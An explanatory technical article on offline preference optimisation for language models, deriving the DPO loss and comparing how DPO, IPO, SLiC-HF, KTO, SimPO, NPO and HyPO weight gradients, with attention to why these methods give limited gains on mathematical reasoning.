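# Offline preference optimisation for language models: how the losses weight gradients, and why they struggle with mathematical reasoning

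## What is offline preference optimisation?

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response), and training adjusts the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. It is called "offline" because the model generates no new responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and developers have since used it or its variants on many openly released chat models.

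Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that repeated rounds of offline preference training did well on general instructions but brought only moderate gains, and sometimes losses, on standard reasoning tasks. This is surprising for mathematics, where a computer can check a final answer to decide which of two solutions is better. Explaining it requires understanding first how a model assigns probability to text, and then what the training changes inside the model.

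### Log-probabilities and gradient steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy, which is reinforcement learning's word for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The response then has probability 0.02. Multiplying hundreds of such numbers soon gives something unmanageably small, so practitioners take (natural) logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

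log 0.5 + log 0.4 + log 0.1 = −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91 = log 0.02

A response's log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a likelier response. One improbable token can account for most of the total, as the third does here. A long response can also have a low log-probability even when every token is likely. For example, a solution of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −32.

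Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

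new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so a loss that multiplies one example's gradient by 0.1 makes that example count a tenth as much. Much of the difference between offline losses lies in these multipliers. All responses share the same parameters, so a step that makes one response more probable will generally change the probability of others.

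Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of this machinery. A developer collects prompts with good responses, and the loss is the negative log-probability of each response, summed over its tokens (Lambert, *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training). For the three-token response, the loss is 3.91. If a gradient step raises the third token's probability from 0.1 to 0.12 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 3.73. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same formula for SFT as for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict general text; the main change is in the data. SFT has no term for bad responses, so it can train a model to imitate a good solution but cannot make use of the fact that another solution is wrong.

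### The feedback pipeline

Comparisons supply that knowledge, and people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3.

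They began with SFT, on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked the model's outputs on a second dataset of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The final stage was reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's outputs to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

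Rankings contain no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend on their rewards r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so labellers should pick A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises the probability to about 0.95, and no finite difference raises it to 1.

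Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The reinforcement learning stage does not simply maximise reward. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For any response, take its log-probability under the policy and subtract its log-probability under the reference model. The result is the log-ratio of that response. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

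If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two models agreed. As Lambert warns, the divergence is not a true distance, although people loosely call it the "KL distance". Swapping the two models in this example gives 0.22.

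The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response with a log-ratio of 5, which the policy makes about 150 times as probable as the reference model does, has 0.5 subtracted from its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

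### What offline methods leave out

The full pipeline requires a lot of computation because it trains more than one large network, and in its last stage the policy has to generate new responses token by token before the reward model can score them. Computing the log-probability of an existing response is much faster, because the model can process all its tokens in one pass.

Offline methods do only the part of preference training that takes little compute. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward can be written in terms of log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, and DPO uses this to replace the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage with one loss on preference pairs. Someone must still produce and label the pairs, and DPO still needs the reference model. But because the dataset is fixed, the reference log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute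 them once and store them. Lambert estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory.

DPO was welcomed partly because of its timing. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of the same course that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce the feedback pipeline at all. People still choose it partly for its lower cost. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, uses DPO specifically to avoid the expense of online training. Lambert credits DPO with about 80 per cent or more of the final performance, though this is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement. In the later lecture, he advises that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

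### Where the responses come from

"Offline" and "online" are better seen as the ends of a scale. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the scale by the number of gradient steps between refreshes of the model that writes the training responses. Training is online if that model is refreshed after every step, so that the responses always come from the latest policy, and offline if it is never refreshed. They also ran "semi-online" versions of DPO, with a refresh every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

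The responses in a fixed dataset often come from the starting model itself, but they can also come from other models. *OffSeeker* sampled several attempts at each task from its own model after SFT, then paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models released in 2025, took their chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and their rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, according to Lambert. DPO can use responses from any source because its loss needs only their log-probabilities.

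The source of the responses still matters. Text that was not sampled from the starting model may be so improbable under the policy that comparing two such texts has little bearing on anything the policy would write. As a partial remedy for public datasets whose original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, so that it starts closer to the data.

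Researchers call responses on-policy when they come from the current policy, though some use the term more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) extends it to responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and describes a compromise in which the developer samples one batch from the model just before offline training begins. Strictly, that batch is on-policy only for the first gradient step, because each later step moves the policy a little further from the model that generated the data.

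### Pairs for mathematics

In mathematics, a program can label solutions without a human judge. It compares a solution's final answer with the known one and returns a verifiable reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Pang and colleagues quote a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A solution that ends in 72 gets a reward of 1, while one that doubles where it should halve ends in 144 and gets 0. Together, the two solutions form a preference pair.

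Pang and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and sorted them into correct and incorrect lists. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, by going down both lists together and returning to the top of any list that ran out. For a problem with 26 correct solutions and four incorrect ones, the ten pairs would contain ten different correct solutions, and each incorrect one would appear two or three times. A round gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They repeated the procedure with each newly trained model, sampling more randomly in the later rounds in the hope of still getting enough incorrect solutions.

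A problem yields no pair if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Pang and colleagues dropped problems without an incorrect solution, but kept the hardest problems by adding the human-written solution to the correct list, so a few of their chosen responses did not come from the model. Lanchantin and colleagues, who drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random, skipped both sorts of problem, which removed roughly half of each batch in their runs. The remaining pairs come from problems the model solves some of the time.

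Lanchantin and colleagues checked answers with a tool that accepts 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 as the same answer. They removed proofs, which answer-matching cannot grade, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can earn the reward. Some solutions still reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, as Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Answer-matching cannot detect these faults, so such solutions enter the dataset as chosen responses. A rejected solution may be sound in every line but one, yet the label applies to all of it.

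Researchers mostly measure the results with a few standard tests. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. MATH500 consists of 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from the MATH dataset. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH as a collection of 12,500 competition-style problems in seven subjects. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest with only fifteen questions per paper, so one question changes a score by almost seven percentage points.

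The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled solution is correct, which Lanchantin and colleagues estimated by averaging over 50 solutions to each problem. Another kind of score counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. Training can raise one score while lowering the other. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, its success rate with one attempt kept rising, while its success rate with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell.

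## How does the sigmoid in DPO set the size of each update?

DPO starts from the same objective as the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the policy that maximises this objective and rearranged the formula to get a loss on preference pairs. That loss contains the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model. In the gradient of the loss, the sigmoid becomes a weight that determines how much each pair changes the model.

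### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, the whole objective is an average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

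log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This resembles a log-ratio between the policy and another model, one that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If it were a log-ratio, its average would be a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the best policy would simply match that other model. The obstacle is that the multiplied probabilities do not add up to 1. Their total is the partition function:

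Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so dividing by it shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. That policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a reference model gives a probability of 0.5 each to a correct solution with reward 1 and an incorrect solution with reward 0. At β = 1, the multipliers are 2.72 and 1, Z is 1.86, and the best policy gives the correct solution a probability of 0.73. At β = 0.1, the correct solution's multiplier is about 22,000 and its probability rises above 0.9999.

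With a real language model, nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible response, and even estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z is 0.62. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

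The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π* then turns the reward model's loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), into the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, and the margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. If Δ is the log-ratio gap, the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, then the margin is βΔ and the loss is −log σ(βΔ).

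DPO loses nothing important when Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They also prove that every reward function has an equivalent of the form "β times a log-ratio", provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. These proofs describe where training should end up, but a developer takes a limited number of gradient steps on a limited number of pairs, and how the policy changes during those steps depends on the gradient.

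### The three parts of the gradient

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they vanish when one differentiates the margin itself. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the result for one pair is

∇L = −β × σ(−βΔ) × [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update. A gradient step subtracts ∇L, so it follows the chosen gradient, which pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, and goes against the rejected gradient, which pushes the rejected response's log-probability down. These two effects can interfere because they act on the same parameters. The constant factor β scales every pair equally. The sigmoid weight, σ(−βΔ), lies between 0 and 1 and differs from pair to pair.

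If the implicit rewards were real rewards, the weight σ(−βΔ) would be the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller picks the rejected response. A pair that the implicit rewards rank wrongly has a weight above 0.5, and a pair that they rank correctly by a wide margin has a weight near 0. The appendix of the DPO paper has the sign inside the sigmoid reversed, which would give more weight to pairs already in the right order. The formula in the main text is correct, and Lambert reaches the same one in his line-by-line derivation.

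The reference model appears in this gradient only inside the sigmoid. RLHF measures a KL penalty on newly generated responses throughout training, but DPO has no separate penalty, so anything that keeps the policy near the reference model must act through the weight. If the weight were constant, the reference model would have no effect on training.

### One pair during training

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first both log-ratios are 0. Every pair then has a margin of 0, a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, however easy or hard it is.

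For example, partway through training with β = 0.1, a pair might have a chosen log-ratio of −5 and a rejected log-ratio of −45. The gap Δ is then 40, the margin is 4, and the weight and loss are both about 0.018. A new pair with a margin of 0 would have about 28 times as much weight. Judged by the loss, the model has almost finished learning this pair, yet the chosen response is about 148 times (e⁵) less probable than it was under the reference model.

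Small changes in each token's probability add up to shifts of this size. If both solutions have 300 tokens and a typical token had a probability of 0.9 under the reference model, the typical probability is now about 0.885 in the chosen solution and 0.775 in the rejected one.

A chosen log-ratio of +20 and a rejected one of −20 would give the same margin, weight and loss, but the model would have made the correct solution far more probable. Lambert points out that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response loses probability, as long as the rejected response loses more. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin cannot tell whether the chosen response has become more or less probable.

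### What β changes

β appears twice in the gradient, once in front of the sigmoid and once inside it, and the two can have opposite effects. The table shows the full coefficient βσ(−βΔ), which multiplies the bracket, for three values of β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while 0.01 comes from a later experiment on the role of the reference model.

| Log-ratio gap Δ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
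|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.0060 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 40 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 0.000000001 |

At a gap of 0, a larger β means a larger update. At a gap of 40 the order is reversed. The update is about twice as large with β = 0.01 as with β = 0.1, and it is almost zero with β = 0.5. The weight falls to 0.018 at a margin of 4, which is a gap of 400 for β = 0.01, 40 for β = 0.1 and 8 for β = 0.5. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model in DPO because each pair loses its influence after the policy has moved only a short way. A very small β has the opposite effect, and at 0.01 the weight hardly distinguishes between pairs until the gaps reach the hundreds.

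Raising β increases a pair's coefficient if its β-scaled margin is below about 1.28 and reduces it if the margin is above that.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same double effect in SimPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-ratio with a response's average log-probability per token. They argue that calling β a scaling factor is incomplete, because it also filters the data: a larger β strengthens the gradients of badly misranked pairs and removes well-separated pairs sooner. In their example, a pair with a gap of 0.5 is almost inactive at β = 10 but still active at β = 5. (The coefficients work out at 0.07 and 0.38.)

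The sigmoid's weighting could explain why the best β varies from one dataset to another. Fan and colleagues reproduce results from β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β to the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 33 per cent on pairs whose responses had similar rewards, but rose from 7 to 31 per cent on pairs with very different rewards. Fan and colleagues suggest that a small β lets many closely matched pairs contribute evenly, while a large one concentrates the training on serious misrankings. This explanation fits the results, but they devised it after seeing them.

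### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues say the weight is important because a naive version without it can cause the model to degenerate. They tried the unlikelihood objective, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with no sigmoid. If both terms have the same coefficient, its gradient is DPO's bracket multiplied by a constant. This objective has no natural stopping point because, although the chosen log-probability can never rise above 0, the rejected one can fall without limit, and its weight in the gradient does not shrink as it falls.

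Rafailov and colleagues' evidence for the degeneration is two sample outputs. Both are attempts to summarise Reddit posts, and both soon break down into the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The paper gives no score for these outputs and no count of how often the failure occurred. Rafailov and colleagues left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, but kept it in a simpler test on the sentiment of film reviews. The samples show that unweighted training can collapse, but not how reliably it does so, or whether a lower learning rate or fewer steps would have prevented it.

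Better evidence comes from research on unlearning, where the aim is to make a trained model forget part of its data. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and lowers the log-probability of the unwanted responses with a constant weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss, deleted the chosen response and kept the rest. The gradient of their loss (NPO) is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

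2σ(β × log-ratio of the unwanted response)

The weight NPO gives each response's gradient is 1 at the start of training and shrinks towards 0 as the response becomes less probable than under the reference model. As β approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 throughout training, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each unweighted step moves the model by 1 unit, and NPO multiplies each step by a weight of e^(−distance). After 1,000 steps the unweighted model has moved 1,000 units and the weighted one about 7. After 10,000 steps they have moved 10,000 and about 9. The weighted model keeps moving, though ever more slowly, because a logarithm has no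 upper limit.

The proof covers logistic regression, a much simpler model with two possible outputs, and assumes that the inputs of different training examples barely overlap. That assumption removes most of the interference between examples, which is a serious problem in language models. So the theorem supports the general idea that a shrinking weight slows a collapse, but it doesn't establish how fast a collapse would happen in an actual DPO run.

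Zhang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They measured how closely the model came to resemble one trained without data on the authors it was supposed to forget. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, while NPO levelled off and stayed stable. Models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish, much like Rafailov and colleagues' two samples.

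The weight was not enough on its own, however, when the task was to forget 10 per cent of the authors. Only NPO with an extra SFT loss on the data to be retained made the model forget them to a meaningful degree and kept most of its general ability.

### What the weight cannot prevent

DPO's weight gives less protection than NPO's because it depends only on the gap between two responses, while NPO's depends on how far the unwanted response itself has fallen. If the chosen log-ratio in the earlier pair also fell to −45, the margin would return to 0 and the DPO weight to 0.5, its value at the start of training. Yet both responses would be e⁴⁵ times less probable than under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the NPO weight on the same rejected response would be 0.022. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't guarantee that DPO will prevent both responses from declining together.

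The weight also cannot change the balance within a pair, because it multiplies the chosen and rejected gradients by the same number. In the worked pair, a weight of 0.018 almost eliminates both the downward push on the rejected response and the upward push on the chosen response, even though the chosen response is still 148 times less probable than it was. Other pairs may help raise its probability again, but this one contributes very little.

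The weight for each step depends on the policy before that step, so a harmful update can affect the weight only at later steps. At the first step every weight is 0.5, and DPO moves in the same direction as the unweighted objective. Developers often train for a single pass through the data, in which case each pair contributes only one update. The weight of that update reflects how updates from other pairs have affected the pair, and the pair is not used again, so it can't receive a lower weight later.

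The optimiser also affects the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, and many later developers use AdamW. Both divide each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying the entire loss by a constant makes little difference to the steps, as Zhang and colleagues remark about AdamW. The β in front of the sigmoid therefore matters less in practice than the formula suggests. The optimiser will also partly undo a fall in weight that all the pairs share, but differences in weight between pairs remain. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW in their language-model experiments, and NPO was still far more stable than gradient ascent, so the optimiser does not cancel the benefit of the weighting altogether.

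The weight is about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero at any finite margin. Each pair therefore keeps pushing the model slightly towards a wider margin, which matters most when the labels are certain.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

A different objection is that the DPO weight can shrink too early. The weight depends on how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, but only the policy's own probabilities matter when someone uses the finished model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one, the policy can improve on it enough to shrink the weight and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

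DPO can reduce a pair's weight while the policy still prefers the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the chosen response's log-probability is 3 below the rejected one's under the reference model, and 1 below it under the policy. The rejected response is still about 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one under the policy, but the log-ratio gap is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the weight has already dropped to 0.119. A loss without a reference model would use only the policy's difference of −1 and give a weight of 0.73.

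How much this matters depends on β. With β = 0.1, the weight in the same example would be 0.45, only slightly below its initial 0.5. But the differences can easily be ten times larger for long responses, and differences of −30 and −10 would bring the weight back to 0.119 at the same β.

Misranked pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models built from Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 general-purpose comparisons. Even the best model, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs. Their comparison used total log-probabilities without adjusting for length, so some of these pairs may be misranked only because the chosen response is longer.

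It is also debatable whether the early fading is a mistake. Under the best policy, a response's log-probability equals its log-probability under the reference model plus r/β, up to a constant that both responses share. In the example, if the chosen response's true reward is 2 points higher, the best policy has a difference of −3 + 2 = −1, which the policy has already reached. The objective trades reward against closeness to the reference model, so it does not guarantee that every chosen response will become the more probable one. This defence is more convincing for matters of taste than for mathematics, where there is little reason to preserve a model's initial preference for a wrong solution.

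When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral by replacing its negative difference with 0. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73. For all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO.

HyPO and DPO were trained from the same SFT model, with the same data and settings and β = 0.01. HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability from 55.9 to 60.4 per cent. It also won 55.9 per cent of comparisons with the DPO model on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following judged by another language model. This is a real but modest improvement. The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 41.2 per cent over DPO, comes from a version that also has a better reference model and an additional fixed margin.

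Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model was right to disagree with it, HyPO trains harder on the error. In mathematics, this could happen when a solution reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Their results on mathematics do not support the change. They tested the full version of HyPO on GSM8K with four starting models, after training on general instructions. It scored below DPO in three of the four cases and below the starting model in all four. The gap between HyPO and DPO was largest for the Llama 3 8B base model, where DPO raised the score from 50.3 to 54.7 per cent and HyPO lowered it to 49.7. The paper nevertheless describes HyPO as maintaining or improving performance on every task. Because the training data was not mathematical, the experiment does not show whether stronger weights on misranked pairs of solutions would help.

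## How do other offline losses weight the same data?

Other offline losses depart further from DPO than HyPO does. Some keep DPO's margin but convert it into a weight with a different function. Others score each response separately, normalise by length or drop the reference model, so their weights no longer depend on DPO's margin.

### The weight as a slope

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as a classification problem. A pair with a positive margin counts as correctly classified, and a loss function f penalises margins that are too small. If m = βΔ is the margin, the loss for one pair is f(m) and its gradient is

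∇L = −β × w(m) × [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)], where w(m) = −f′(m)

The bracket is the same as in DPO. The weight w(m) is minus the slope of the loss, so a pair has a large effect where the loss is steep and none where it is flat. Tang and colleagues require the slope to be negative at a margin of 0, which ensures that training begins by widening the margin.

Statisticians used all four losses in this table for classification long before anyone applied them to language models.

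| | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC-HF) | Squared (IPO) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss f(m) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | max(0, 1 − m) | (m − 1)² | e^(−m) |
| Weight w(m) | σ(−m) | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 2(1 − m) | e^(−m) |
| m = −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 6 | 7.39 |
| m = 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| m = 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 | 0.14 |
| m = 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 | 0.0067 |

The important difference between the losses is how the weight changes down each column. As the margin falls from 0 to −2, the weight rises 1.8-fold for the logistic loss, threefold for the squared loss and more than sevenfold for the exponential loss, but stays the same for the hinge loss. The overall size of the numbers in a column matters little, because optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor.

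SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses the hinge loss, which comes from support vector machines. A pair has full weight until its margin reaches 1 and zero weight after that. The table simplifies the method. Tang and colleagues note that the original SLiC algorithm also has a supervised component, and *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that need no reference model.

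IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses the squared loss to stop margins from growing indefinitely when the labels are certain. Its weight becomes negative above a margin of 1, so training then reduces the margin. AdaBoost, an older classification algorithm, uses the exponential loss, but no offline preference method did when Tang and colleagues wrote their paper.

Tang and colleagues show that, at small margins, each smooth loss resembles the squared loss with β multiplied by the ratio of the smooth loss's curvature to its slope at 0. The ratio is 0.5 for the logistic loss, so DPO at β = 0.2 starts out much like the squared loss at β = 0.1. Once the margin is large enough, the logistic and exponential losses keep widening it, while the hinge loss leaves it unchanged and the squared loss reduces it.

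These differences had little effect on the best achievable results in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps with each loss and many values of β, then judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks had similar heights and KL divergences across losses. The squared loss did best with β around 1, while most of the others did best around 10. In another test, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

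One possible explanation is that the weight mainly stops further training on pairs the model has already learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, divided DPO's training pairs into three groups by weight and measured how much each group moved the model towards the responses it eventually gave. They conclude that the weighting mainly guards against overfitting and adds little useful information about reward. If so, any curve that falls at large margins should have most of the same effect. Both studies used general preference data, though, so the choice of curve could still matter more in mathematics.

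Tang and colleagues also include the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², which statisticians have found robust to outliers. Its weight peaks at about 0.30 when the margin is −0.7 and falls on both sides, reaching 0.013 at a margin of −5. (The loss is therefore not convex, although the paper groups it with convex losses.) A badly misranked pair has little influence, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also means the model learns little from correctly labelled pairs that it badly misranks.

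### Scoring responses one at a time

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), has a similar peak but learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. The name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. In KTO, the reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, describes z as an average over the prompts in the dataset.

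KTO gives each response a value:

- desirable response: λσ(β(log-ratio − z))
- undesirable response: λσ(β(z − log-ratio))

The loss is λ minus this value. The constant λ can differ between the two labels, so a developer can compensate for a dataset with many more correct solutions than incorrect ones. *MR-Align* (2025), a study of factual accuracy in reasoning models, cites this tolerance of imbalance as an advantage over DPO.

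KTO weights the gradient of a response by λβσ(u)σ(−u), where u = β(log-ratio − z). Without the factor λβ, the weight is 0.25 at u = 0, 0.105 at u = ±2, and 0.0066 at u = ±5. KTO therefore gives little weight to a correct solution whose probability is already far above its value under the reference model, or has fallen far below it. DPO would give a large weight to a correct solution whose probability had fallen that far, provided that the probability of its rejected partner had not fallen as well.

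Because KTO doesn't need pairs, it can also train on problems that the model always or never solves. But it can't use the fact that two solutions answer the same problem. A correct solution to an easy problem gets the same weight as a correct solution to a hard one if their log-ratios are equal.

### A target margin without a reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which scores a response by its average log-probability per token, keeps DPO's pairs and sigmoid but requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin γ:

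L = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y. If s is the difference between the first two terms, the weight is σ(γ − s), which equals 0.5 when the chosen response leads by exactly γ. A developer doesn't need to store or run a reference model, but the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

SimPO's weights, unlike DPO's, differ between pairs from the start, because the model already assigns different probabilities to the two responses. SimPO also avoids the "premature satisfaction" that HyPO was meant to fix.

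The target margin, γ, can defeat the purpose of the weight. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO at three values of γ. On pairs with similar rewards, the win rate was 49.5 per cent at γ = 1, 46.9 per cent at γ = 3 and 3.2 per cent at γ = 6. On pairs with very different rewards, it stayed between 30 and 31.5 per cent.

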